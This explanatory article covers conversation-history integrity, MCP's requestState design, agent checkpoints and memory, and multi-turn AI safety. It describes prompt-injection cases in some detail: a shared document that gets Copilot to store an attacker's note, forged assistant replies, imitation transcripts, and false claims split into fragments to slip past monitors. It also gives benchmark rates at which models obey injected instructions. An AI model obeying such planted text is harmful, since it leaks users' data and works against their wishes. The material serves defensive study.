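
### The cost to developers

Programs that shorten conversations need the most changes. A common method replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones word for word. If a program replaces the first 80 of 100 messages, every reasoning block in the last 20 fails the check because the history before it has changed. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, points out that a program can always pass the check by sending only a single summary and the new message. That request contains no old reasoning blocks,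 but the model also loses the exact wording of the recent messages.

Anthropic's server-side compaction avoids that choice. Since 14 September, developers have been able to ask the API to summarize part of a conversation. The API returns the summary in a signed block, which the program sends in place of the old messages. The program can keep the recent turns, and their reasoning can stay valid. The signature shows where the summary came from, but the summary may still repeat a forged message because the server summarizes whatever the client sent.

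Programs that insert temporary reminders or change their tools mid-conversation can instead add a message where the change takes effect, as Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains. They can also mark a reminder so that the server shows it to the model for only one turn. The program keeps sending the reminder on later turns so that the history stays the same, but the server leaves it out of the model's input and the developer isn't charged for it.

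Many of these edits were already expensive before the check existed. Anthropic caches the processed form of text that a program sends repeatedly, and charges less when a new request begins with the same text. On Fable 5.1, 100,000 tokens cost 2.5 cents to read from this cache and a dollar at the normal input price. Changing an early message makes the cached text after it unusable, so developers of long-running agents had a reason to leave the history alone. Dropping reasoning blocks also adds to the cost, because the request stops matching the cache from that point on and the model may have to repeat some of its reasoning. Anthropic recommends dropping them only as a temporary measure.

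Removing private data from a conversation can also mean losing the model's reasoning, and developers can't avoid this by rewriting their code. If a user pastes a password into message 5 of a 40-message conversation, the model may have repeated it in its reasoning at any later point, and the developer can't read the encrypted blocks to check. Removing all the later blocks, as Anthropic advises, removes nearly all the model's reasoning. The developer would have good reason to remove these blocks even without the prefix check, given what Panfilov and colleagues found in published blocks.

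Programs that switch between models lose less reasoning if they keep the full history. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 for one question, the server drops Fable's blocks for that request. The blocks remain in the program's copy of the history, so Fable 5.1 can read them again when the conversation returns to it. A program that deletes unreadable blocks from its history loses them permanently. Some older models also don't accept system messages partway through a conversation. The program should leave these messages out when it calls the older model and restore them for the newer one, or the history will no longer match.

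Services that forward requests make this harder to test. According to OpenRouter, a changed history causes an error on Fable 5.1 with some providers but not others, and those that don't yet enforce the check may start to. OpenRouter passes the error on instead of dropping the blocks for the developer. A program can therefore work in testing and fail in production with no change to its code, as some programs that sent requests through LiteLLM did in February.

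## Agent frameworks: resumable requests, checkpoints and memory

An encrypted reasoning block lets a model continue after a tool call. The tool may also have to stop halfway, for instance to ask the user which files to delete, and then needs its own way to resume. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which until July 2026 kept this kind of state in server-side sessions. The 28 July revision removed those sessions, so some of the state now passes through the client.

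### Why MCP gave up sessions

In the previous version of the Model Context Protocol, a client and a server began with a handshake. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client sent with every later request. An operator running several copies of the server had to send each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared session store. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both the handshake and the identifier. Each request now includes its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it.

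The change mainly makes large services cheaper and simpler to run. It also improves security. JFrog found that attackers could predict session identifiers in oatpp-mcp, and a server that supports only the new version avoids this flaw because it has no session identifiers.

Applications can still keep their own state. The Model Context Protocol release candidate announcement (2026) recommends handles, which are identifiers that a tool returns and the model passes back later. For example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns a `basket_id`, which the model passes to another tool to add an item.

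MCP's designers often prefer handles to hidden sessions because the model can read them and use them across several tools. But this puts the handle in the conversation history, where it may end up in logs and shared transcripts. The model also chooses which handle to send, and text planted in a web page might influence that choice. The server therefore has to check that the basket belongs to the user making the request, even if the handle is hard to guess, as the shop should have done when Ana asked for Ben's invoice.

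### A tool call that stops to ask

Questions to the user were especially awkward under the old design. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the new method, describes what could happen on a service with two instances. Instance A receives a tool call, opens a long-lived connection and sends the user a question over it. The user's answer arrives as a separate request, which may go to instance B while instance A is still waiting for it.

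A shared database solves this, but Roth and McCaffrey call it extremely expensive for a simple tool such as a weather service. The operator also has to decide when to delete unfinished calls, since a user may answer after several days or never.

In the new method, the server ends the request instead of waiting. It returns its questions and a value called `requestState`, which contains what the server needs to continue. The client collects the answers, then resends the original call with them and an exact copy of `requestState`.

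Roth and McCaffrey illustrate this with a bug tracker that requires extra information when somebody closes a bug:

| Round | What the client sends | What the server returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to mark bug 4522 as resolved | A question: how was it resolved? |
| 2 | The same call and the answer "Duplicate" | A question: which bug does it duplicate? Also a `requestState` containing "Duplicate" |
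| 3 | The same call, the answer "4301" and the `requestState` | Confirmation that bug 4522 duplicates bug 4301 |

The first response needs no `requestState`, because the client resends the original arguments every time. The second does, because each retry contains only the answers from the latest round, as Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains. A different instance could handle each of the three rounds without storing anything.

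A server can also return `requestState` without a question. An overloaded instance can use it to give the client its intermediate results, which the client holds until it retries. Another instance can then continue from that point.

The method is useful for tools that should ask users before they act. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says the company's server already ran without sessions, which made it difficult to ask such questions. Supabase now plans to have its tools ask users to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data.

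### When the client edits the state

The `requestState` in the bug tracker example is encoded in base64, which anyone can decode. A user who changed "Duplicate" to "Fixed" would gain little, since they could have chosen "Fixed" in the first place.

Editing the state can do more harm when it records how far the tool has got. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a tool that asks for confirmation before it deletes files. Its state contains a step number and the names of the files. If a client moves the step number forward and substitutes another file, the server may delete that file as though the user had confirmed it. The hidden price field has the same weakness, because the server trusts a value that the client can change.

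The release candidate announcement in May used a very similar value as its example, an unprotected `requestState` with a step number and three file names. The example in the final specification, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, instead uses the placeholder "AEAD-protected blob", where AEAD means authenticated encryption.

The Model Context Protocol specification sets out rules for servers that use `requestState`, most of which correspond to a failure on the web:

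| Rule for the server | Status | Web failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the value as input that an attacker controls | Required | Shops trusted hidden fields because customers didn't normally see them |
| Protect its integrity if it affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, and reject it if the check fails | Required | Sites accepted unprotected login cookies, or turned off the ViewState check |
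| Include the logged-in user in the protected data, and check that the same user returns it | Recommended | Attackers could move a genuine cookie to another browser |
| Include a short expiry time | Recommended | WSJ.com left it to the browser to enforce expiry |
| Identify the original request, for example by its method and a hash of its main arguments | Recommended | ASP.NET accepted data made for one purpose as a login ticket, and services accepted tokens meant for others |
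| Enforce single use on the server wherever a value must count only once | Required | Rails customers could restore credit they had already spent |

A server may leave out integrity protection only if tampering can cause nothing worse than a failed request. This exception is much narrower than Microsoft's old advice on the ViewState check, but it still relies on the developer's judgement. Even the bug tracker doesn't seem to qualify, because a client can change what the server records by editing the resolution.

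The final version's rule on integrity is stricter than Roth and McCaffrey's proposal, which recommended encryption "if tampering is a concern". They also suggested that a signed JWT would keep the state confidential, although anyone who has a signed JWT can read it. However, they required servers to bind user-specific data to that user, which the final version only recommends.

#### Single use

Suppose a tool adds a gift card's value to a customer's account after the customer confirms. If the customer sends the same `requestState` twice within a minute, both requests pass every check. As with the Rails credit, the server can reject the second request only if it has kept a record of the first.

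Körbächer recommends keeping such a record only for operations that need it, such as redemptions and deletions. Looking up the weather twice does no harm, so a weather tool can stay stateless. This is a better compromise than Rails offered, because the developer can decide for each tool instead of choosing one kind of session for the whole site.

#### Consent

Protecting `requestState` doesn't prove that anyone asked the user. The client also supplies the answers, so a dishonest client can skip the question and return "yes". When asked where to put a database, the sample client in the Python guide to this method returns a fixed region without consulting anyone.

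A confirmation step can therefore protect a user from a mistaken or manipulated model if the application showing the question is honest. It can't protect the server from a dishonest client, so the server still has to check whether the user is allowed to delete the file.

### What the Python SDK does by default

MCP's official Python SDK (software development kit) is a library that handles the details of the protocol for developers. Its standard server protects `requestState` automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. The developer's code reads and writes plain text, and the library encrypts it before sending it and checks it when it comes back.

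The source code in Model Context Protocol's *request_state* uses AES-256-GCM, a standard form of authenticated encryption. If the bug tracker ran on this SDK, the token it returned in round 2 would contain roughly this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| State | "Duplicate" |
| Times | When the server issued the token, and an expiry time ten minutes later |
| Request | The method `tools/call` and the tool `update_work_item` |
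| Arguments | A hash of the bug number and its new status |
| Audience | The name of the server |
| User | The user's identity, if the SDK has checked their login |

The library decrypts the token and compares these fields with the new request before the tool's code runs. If the client sends a different bug number in round 3, the hash of the arguments no longer matches and the library rejects the call.

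The library also rejects the request if its checking code, including any encryption code the developer has supplied, fails unexpectedly. The client always receives the same message, "Invalid or expired requestState", and the server logs the actual reason. Using one message prevents the kind of leak that turned ASP.NET into a padding oracle. In keeping with RFC 8725, the tokens don't specify their algorithm, so the client can't influence how the server checks them.

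The ten-minute limit applies to each round, because the server issues a new token with each question. A user answering five questions could take almost 50 minutes in total. Developers can change the limit.

#### Keys

The SDK generates a random key when the server process starts, so a developer with a single process doesn't have to copy one from a manual or an online generator. Developers who supply their own key must use at least 32 bytes. The library also rejects a number as a key, because Python could silently turn the number 32 into a key of 32 zero bytes.

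Unlike ASP.NET, which allowed only one machine key at a time, the Python SDK accepts a list. It encrypts new tokens with the first key and accepts tokens made with any key on the list, which lets an operator replace a key without interrupting anyone:

1. Add the new key in second place on every instance. The old key still encrypts new tokens.
2. Move the new key to first place. Tokens made with the old key still work.
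3. Once every instance has made that change, wait ten minutes and remove the old key.

The order matters because an instance that began encrypting with the new key too early would produce tokens that other instances couldn't read.

This procedure is for routine changes. If an attacker has stolen the old key, the operator should remove it everywhere at once. Affected users would only have to restart their current tool call.

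### What the developer still has to do

The automatic key works only if the same process receives every round, because each process generates its own, as ASP.NET's machines did. The SDK's guide describes mismatched keys as the most common cause of rejected tokens. The failure is safe but annoying, and giving all the processes a shared key fixes it.

Mistakes in identifying users are harder to notice, because requests continue to work. Some companies check logins in a separate program in front of the MCP server. The SDK then receives no user identity, and it skips the user check unless the developer supplies one. In other setups, the login information identifies only the client software, so everyone who uses the same application may count as one user. A token stolen from one of them would then work for the others, as long as the rest of the request matched.

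The developer may also have to keep track of which question the user answered. If a tool uses the SDK's built-in system for questions, the library ties each answer to the exact wording the client received, so the server sends the question again when the developer deploys a version that rewords it. If the wording includes the current time or a changing price, every earlier answer looks out of date, and the server repeats the question until the client gives up.

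If the developer builds the state by hand, the library can't connect an answer to its question. A tool that stores only "yes" might treat a user's agreement to delete a draft as agreement to delete an archive. The developer has to store an identifier for the question with the answer and check that it matches on the next round.

Developers also have to enforce single use themselves. The library's checking code doesn't record which tokens it has accepted, so it would accept the gift card customer's token twice. Developers who use the SDK's low-level server have to turn on all of the protection themselves.

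SDKs for other languages have different defaults. According to Model Context Protocol's *server/requestStateCodec*, version 2 of the TypeScript SDK doesn't protect the state by default. It offers a helper that adds an HMAC and a ten-minute expiry time, but the developer has to connect it to the server. The helper doesn't encrypt the state, and it ties the state to a user or a request only if the developer writes a function to do so.

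Model Context Protocol's C# guide, *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, gives examples that track progress with plain values such as "step-1" and "step-2", or with unprotected base64, and it doesn't mention integrity protection. The two-step tool only asks for a name and an age and then greets the user, so a client gains nothing by skipping a step. A developer who copied the pattern into a payment tool would let clients skip the confirmation. All three kinds of server have to follow the same specification, but only the Python one protects the value by default.

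### Where the state ends up

A developer can also keep the state on the server and put only a reference to it in `requestState`. Körbächer compares a value that lists the files to delete with one, such as `pending:7f3a9c21`, that only refers to a record on the server. The first is like the language cookie and the second is like the session cookie, with the same advantages and drawbacks.

Körbächer suggests sending the state itself for small, short operations and a reference to it when the data is large, sensitive or likely to change while the client is away. Either way, the developer should leave out anything the server can safely work out from the original arguments.

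The specification tells clients not to read or interpret `requestState`, but an application may still copy it into its logs or its record of the conversation. Users who share those records can't tell what they are sharing, as the developers who published encrypted reasoning blocks discovered. Anyone who finds the log can read the state if it is only signed, and anyone who also has the key can read it if it is encrypted. That risk lasts as long as the log exists, even though the token stopped working after ten minutes.

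### Checkpoints

By default, the `requestState` token expires after ten minutes, which is long enough for a user to confirm a deletion but too short if a manager won't approve a purchase until after the weekend. An agent's software can save the token and resume the request from another process, as the Python guide suggests, but only until the token expires. A longer limit would help, but it would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

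Roth and McCaffrey recommend server-side storage for tools that build up a lot of state or keep working in the background. MCP's Tasks extension supports this by giving the client a handle for checking on a job. Its designers removed the request that lists all tasks because, without sessions, a server couldn't safely limit the list to the requesting client's tasks.

Agent frameworks are libraries for building agents. Many can save a checkpoint, a copy of an agent's messages, tool results and position in its task. If the process running the agent crashes or has to wait for a person, another process can load the checkpoint and continue.

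The operator usually keeps checkpoints in its own database, so, as with server-side sessions, a visitor can't edit them directly. But a shop's session record mostly contains values that the shop's own code wrote, while much of a checkpoint comes from sources such as users' messages, web pages and model replies that those pages have influenced. A checkpoint may therefore contain untrustworthy content even if the database itself can be trusted.

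This becomes dangerous when loading a checkpoint rebuilds objects, as ASP.NET did with ViewState. Vulnerabilities published in 2025 in LangChain, a popular agent framework, and LangGraph, its companion for long-running agents, involved unsafe deserialization. LangChain used a reserved key to mark its own objects in saved data but didn't escape ordinary data that contained the same key, so data from a user or a model could turn into an object when the program loaded it. LangGraph's checkpoint loader accepted a format in which the saved data could specify what code to run.

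A MAC wouldn't necessarily have prevented either problem. If the framework saves the attacker's data, it also computes a valid tag for it, just as ASP.NET could produce a genuine login ticket from client-supplied text. The software can address the cause by escaping outside data when saving it, so that it isn't later loaded as an object, and by rebuilding only objects whose classes are on a short list.

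Körbächer gives similar advice for `requestState`, warning that a server should never turn it directly into live objects. The server should first read only what it needs to find the key and verify the value, then check the contents against a strict schema and size limits, and only then create the objects.

Checkpoints can also be out of date. Suppose a manager approves a purchase on Friday, the agent saves the approval in a checkpoint, and the company withdraws the manager's spending authority on Sunday. On Monday the checkpoint is unaltered, but the agent shouldn't complete the purchase. It can catch the change by checking the manager's authority again immediately before paying.

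### Long-term memory

A checkpoint usually affects only the task it belongs to, but an agent's long-term memory can affect any later conversation. This memory consists of notes the agent saves for future use, such as a user's preferences or facts about a project. In June 2026 Microsoft described how it protects the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work.

Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack based on cases that Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror reported to the company. A user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions to disclose the user's schedule. The assistant reads the document but does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's text in its memory. From then on, the attacker receives updates to the user's schedule.

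The assistant, which has permission to write the note, has written it for the attacker. As in other cases of prompt injection, nobody forges any history, so a MAC on the note would pass every later check. Encrypting the stored notes, as Microsoft does, doesn't help either.

#### Checks before saving

Microsoft therefore examines memories before storing them. Classifiers scan for prompt injection and remove malicious text. A second check, Task Adherence, scans for actions that don't match what the user wants. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a document and the assistant tries to save a rule about sharing calendars, the mismatch is suspicious.

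Both checks depend on judging what a text means, so they can produce errors that comparing two tags can't. Microsoft gives no figures for how many planted memories the checks catch or how many legitimate ones they block.

Microsoft's design principles also call for recording where each memory came from. The note "send my schedule to this address every Monday" is reasonable if the user asked for it but alarming if it came from a shared document, and a record of the source lets the software treat the two cases differently.

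The delay in Microsoft's example makes it hard to record where the note came from. The assistant saves the note during a conversation with the user, so a label naming only that conversation would make the note look like the user's own request. The software has to trace the note back to the document from several days earlier. A model may also combine a user's remark and a line from a web page into one sentence, in which case a cautious system would trust the whole note only as much as its least reliable source.

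A MAC that covers the label as well as the text can stop someone with access to the database from relabelling a stranger's text as the user's, though it can't show that the note is harmless.

#### Checks before use

Microsoft's principles treat each retrieval of a memory as a new decision about risk. Before an agent uses a note, the software should check it again for relevance, freshness and tampering. For example, a note of a supplier's bank account may be correct when the assistant saves it but wrong a year later.

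Some of the rules can be enforced without judging the text. Ordinary access controls can keep one user's memories away from another user or company. Microsoft advises developers to enforce such limits outside the model, because instructions in a prompt aren't a reliable security boundary. An agent that has read a malicious document might ignore an instruction not to open other people's notes, but it can't retrieve them if the database blocks its access.

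Microsoft also wants users to be able to review, edit and delete what the assistant remembers. Copilot records memory updates in the organization's audit logs, and Microsoft aims to let investigators trace a memory from its source to its effect on later conversations. They need that trail because deleting the malicious document doesn't delete the memory. They also need to search beyond the conversation in which the assistant read the document, because in Microsoft's example the assistant saved the harmful note days later.

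## What verified history can and cannot do for multi-turn safety

The harmful note in Microsoft's example would pass an integrity check because the assistant really did write it. A genuine conversation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a theatre's website has a chatbot that answers questions about a murder mystery with six suspects, and its instructions forbid it to reveal the murderer. The secret could get out in any of these ways:

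| What happens | Did the turns take place? | Would a signature over the history stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor adds an assistant message that offers to name the murderer, and the model keeps the promise | No | Yes |
| A visitor asks about one suspect's alibi at a time, and the chatbot truthfully confirms five of them | Yes | No |
| A visitor asks for a summary of the reviews, and the chatbot obeys a line in one review that tells it to name the murderer | Yes | No |

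The alibi questions are hard to catch because each answer is acceptable on its own, and only the combination reveals who the murderer is. The review is a prompt injection, which leaves the history accurate. The signed history that Russinovich and Salem proposed would protect the theatre only from the forged offer.

### Imitation history inside a message

A shop's server reads the price from the field named "price". If a customer types "price=1" into the box for delivery notes, the server treats it as part of the note. Software sometimes treats data as commands, as LangChain did when it loaded saved text as an object. But such formats have exact rules, so a programmer can fix the mistake permanently.

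The chat template joins all the messages into one sequence, so the model doesn't receive them as separate fields. A server can remove role markers from a user's message, but it can't remove everything that reads like a transcript, because people paste interviews and chat logs into chatbots for good reasons. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that models at the time couldn't reliably separate a user's message from the history around it, and could mistake an imitation conversation inside the message for a real one.

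Even if a website stops visitors from editing the conversation history, they can still type an imitation of it into a message. A signature doesn't help, because the user did send that message and a tag over it is correct. Storing the history on the server doesn't help either.

Giovanny and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who cut the success rate of one type of injection from 96 percent to zero by keeping instructions and data in separate channels. The method suits web pages and files, which an agent's software can label as data, but it suits chat messages less well because a user's message is supposed to contain instructions.

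### The instruction hierarchy

Developers also train models to rank instructions by their source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) credits this idea, the instruction hierarchy, to Wallace and colleagues (2024). An instruction's rank depends on how far the system's designer trusts its source, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one. Most research ranks system messages first, then user messages, then tool results. In these terms, a jailbreak is a user's instruction that overrides the system's rules, and a prompt injection is an instruction in a tool result that overrides the user's.

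*IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset for training models on such conflicts and adds the rule that the later of two equally ranked instructions wins. In one example, a system message bans the word "pixel" in any context, and the user asks for its definition. The reply at first avoids the word by describing a "picture element", but then mentions pixels per inch.

Researchers disagree about where conversation history should rank in the instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks it below the user and above tools, while *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) puts it in the lowest tier with tools and documents. Content also doesn't always take the rank of the message that contains it. For example, Anthropic's API delivers tool results inside user messages, but *When Context Gets Root* (2026) still counts them as tool results.

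OpenAI (2025) gave a more detailed ranking in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, then developers', then users', and then defaults that a model can drop if the context suggests it. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted text in any message come last, with "No Authority". The model also shouldn't let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules.

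If a model followed these rules perfectly, a forged reply couldn't give anyone permission. The theatre's chatbot would disregard its supposed offer, because the operator's instruction outranks it. A forged system or developer message would still be dangerous, because the model has learned to obey those roles. A forged reply could also mislead the model about facts. The model might believe an invented statement that the box office has approved a refund, and act on it, even though the statement isn't an instruction.

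OpenAI reorganized the rules in its Model Spec around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar". A new section covers memories, earlier conversations and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. An earlier update, in August, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges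 that its production models don't yet fully match it.

### How well models follow the ranking

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. The three work at HiddenLayer, an AI security company. In some tests, the user asked for something the system message had forbidden. In others, a tool result contained an instruction the user hadn't given. The models obeyed the higher-ranking instruction in these percentages of tests:

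| Model | System against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Grok's results show that a model can resist users well and still follow instructions in text from third parties. Open-weight models did worse than closed ones, especially with tool results, where they averaged 55.5 percent compared with 79.3 percent for closed models. The models succeeded on more than 96 percent of similar tasks without a conflict, so general incompetence doesn't explain the failures.

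On average, models resisted 80.3 percent of injected instructions to disclose information but only 49.8 percent of those to change the language, wording or format of the answer. An agent that answers in the wrong language does less harm than one that leaks a customer's data, so the overall average makes the models look somewhat less safe than they are.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that earlier research found models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and that explaining the hierarchy in the prompt helped little. McCauley and colleagues got a more mixed result. A detailed warning about prompt injection raised average resistance to instructions in tool results from 63.4 to 76.2 percent. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, while Qwen 3 stayed at about 5 percent.

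A persistent attacker can succeed even against a model with a high score. GPT 5.4 fails 2.8 percent of the time with tool results. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. Guessing an 80-bit MAC would take on the order of 2^80 attempts.

These tests each contain a single user request, so they don't show what happens in a long conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI have also since released stronger models. Some of the tests start from a history that McCauley and colleagues wrote, including a tool call the model never made. A provider that rejected every invented history would block this kind of safety research too.

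### The coverage theorem

Giovanny and colleagues set out which attacks software outside the model can catch. They divide the model's input into the stored history, outside content such as documents and tool results, and the current prompt. An attack belongs to whichever of these the attacker must be able to change for it to work. Each has its own check:

- **History.** After every turn, the software stores a hash of the conversation. Before the next turn it computes the hash again and compares the two.
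- **Outside content.** Each piece must have a record of its source, role and time, which the software compares with a list of expected sources. The check also looks for imitations of role markers.
- **Prompt.** A filter looks for wording typical of an order to override other instructions.

If the history or content check fails, the software restores the last clean version before the model reads anything.

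According to the coverage theorem, the history check stops every attack that consists of a single change to the history, and it never flags an unchanged history. This is because any edit changes at least one byte and therefore the hash, while an unedited history keeps the same hash. The comparison doesn't involve the model, so the result is the same for every model. The theorem makes a similar claim for outside content, but only when the record of its origin is wrong. A false page from a trusted site that an intruder has taken over will pass the check.

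The theorem also assumes that the software assembling the input can be trusted, that nobody can find two histories with the same hash, and that the attacker can't change the stored hashes or the list of sources. Giovanny and colleagues tested a violation of the last assumption. When the attacker replaced the stored hash along with the history, the check caught 0 of 20 changes. CAT's session cookies had the same weakness because their checksum was unkeyed. A MAC would prevent such forgeries but not replay.

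Much of the theorem follows from its definitions, since each class of attack is defined by the component that its check guards. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is complete by construction. The theorem is most useful for identifying what it doesn't cover, such as false statements from someone with permission to write to the history and attacks split into several harmless-looking pieces.

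### Eight defences under the same tests

The experiments comprised 3,249 sessions with Google's Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-4.5-Air and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. A typical session had 15 turns. On the fifth turn, the researchers introduced a false claim, such as an arithmetic error, by rewriting an earlier reply, inventing a source or ordering the model to accept the claim. They then checked whether the model adopted it.

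The history check detected all 126 rewritten histories on Gemini and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini. It raised no false alarms in 600 sessions with an unchanged history, which puts the true false-alarm rate below 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The test mainly confirms that the software works, because a byte comparison should produce this result.

Giovanny and colleagues then compared eight families of defences. Three use cryptography, four are classic defences against prompt injection, and the last is a group of gates that block or neutralize instructions from outside. All figures are percentages:

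| Defence | Rewritten histories detected | Override orders detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the history | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Signature on each change | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hash checked against a ledger | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Delimiters around outside text | 10 | 100 | 45 |
| Repeating the original instruction | 10 | 100 | 35 |
| Warning the model | 10 | 100 | 35 |
| Testing whether the model still obeys a known instruction | 10 | 100 | 50 |
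| Gate: refuse anything suspicious | Not tested | 100 | 40 |
| Gates: separate the channels, or refuse according to the text's origin | Not tested | 100 | 0 |

The researchers' versions of the classic defences reacted to terms such as "peer-reviewed", which also occur in ordinary conversation. The simplest gate likewise flagged every harmless session that contained instruction-like wording. The other two gates raised no false alarms but gave no protection once the researchers reworded the override orders. A language model acting as a guard flagged only 46.8 percent of the turns that contained an override order, and it also flagged 4.5 percent of harmless turns with similar wording.

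Perfect detection of rewritten history made little difference to the models' behaviour, because rewriting history was a weak attack in these tests. With no defence, Gemini adopted a claim planted this way in 0.1 or 3.6 percent of turns, depending on how the researchers planted it, and GLM in 2.5 or 5.6 percent. With the check in place, GLM's rates were 2.7 and 4.7 percent. Ordering Gemini to accept the claim worked in 94.0 percent of turns, and the history check can't detect such an order. Kaya and colleagues found much larger effects from forged replies, but their attacker wanted the chatbot to do something, such as write code, rather than accept a false claim.

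The combined checks worked better against planted documents. In ten cases from a published set of attacks, they reduced adoption from 70 percent to zero, because the documents had no record of their origin. A history check alone didn't have this effect.

The checks added 11.6 percent to the typical response time on Gemini and 13.8 percent on GLM, missing the researchers' target of less than 5 percent. Hashing takes microseconds, so most of the extra half-second on Gemini probably has another cause. Giovanny and colleagues cite two systems with less overhead. Jin and colleagues' system (2026) verifies an agent's stored state and adds 2 to 4 percent to the total time. Saidi's system (2026) signs each change to an agent's memory, typically in less than five milliseconds.

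#### False claims in pieces

Another experiment resembles the questions about alibis. The researchers split a false claim into fragments that looked harmless and contained no orders. They also tried invented reasoning, which misled neither model. None of the checks flagged any of the 120 sessions. Gemini adopted the claim more often as the number of fragments grew, from 19.5 percent of turns with three fragments to 30.0 percent with six and 34.1 percent with ten. GLM adopted it in 17.7 percent of turns with six.

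The checks failed because they examine one fragment at a time, while the model draws its conclusion from all of them. The effect on behaviour is less certain. The researchers set a threshold of 50 percent adoption in advance, and no version reached it, even though they strengthened the attacks partway through. Lin and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, report 75 percent success for a similar attack on an agent's memory.

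The study covers only false beliefs, not dangerous requests, so it provides little evidence of how often a forged history would get a model to break a safety rule. Giovanny and colleagues measured adoption on only two models, both lightweight, and most sessions ended after 15 turns. A single language model judged most of the responses, although two people who checked a sample agreed with 97.3 and 95.0 percent of its labels.

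### What classifiers and auditors gain

A forged history can mislead both the safety classifiers that providers run on conversations and the people who read transcripts after something has gone wrong. If a developer's request contains an invented reply with dangerous advice, a classifier run on the whole request may attribute the advice to the model, and an auditor who later finds the request in a log may do the same. Tags on the model's replies would let both identify the text that came from the model. Providers also need this information to choose a remedy, because a harmful genuine reply is a reason to improve the model, while a forged one may be a reason to investigate the account.

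Missing turns can be as misleading as invented ones. Suppose the theatre has a monitor that counts how many suspects the chatbot has cleared. A visitor who can edit the history can delete the first four answers before asking about the fifth suspect, so the monitor receives only a single harmless question. Tags might not reveal the gap, so the monitor needs the server's own record, including any turns the visitor has deleted.

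A complete record of one conversation may not be enough, because the visitor can open five conversations and ask about a different suspect in each. To notice this, the theatre would have to recognize the visitor and keep the earlier conversations, which conflicts with a promise not to retain data.

### Monitoring whole conversations

To catch attacks made of harmless pieces, Giovanny and colleagues recommend monitoring how the whole conversation develops. They didn't test such a monitor, and research they cite suggests that a good one is hard to build. Leong (2026) studied a behavioural pattern that separated attacks from normal use almost perfectly in evaluation, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But under realistic conditions, it flagged nearly every harmless conversation that developed in the same way.

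Even a monitor that kept its accuracy would raise many false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are attacks, and the monitor catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

The operator therefore has to choose a response that does little damage when the alarm is false. In tests by Lan and colleagues (2026), the choice of response changed the amount of legitimate work an agent completed by a factor of about five. Refusing everything prevented the most work, while blocking only particular actions preserved more of it. The theatre's chatbot could decline further questions about alibis and keep selling tickets. In a more serious case, the software could pass the conversation to a person.

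A provider can also monitor the model's internal activity. Dong and colleagues (2026) trained simple detectors on this activity that usually identified when a model had read injected instructions, scoring above 0.90 on the same scale. They also found that models sometimes recognize a false premise and go along with it anyway, so they used the detector to trigger extra reasoning about the injection. A website operator who uses the model through an API can't monitor its internal activity, because the API returns only the model's output.

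It would be simpler for the theatre to leave the murderer's name and the alibis out of its chatbot's instructions, since the chatbot doesn't need them to sell tickets or describe the cast.
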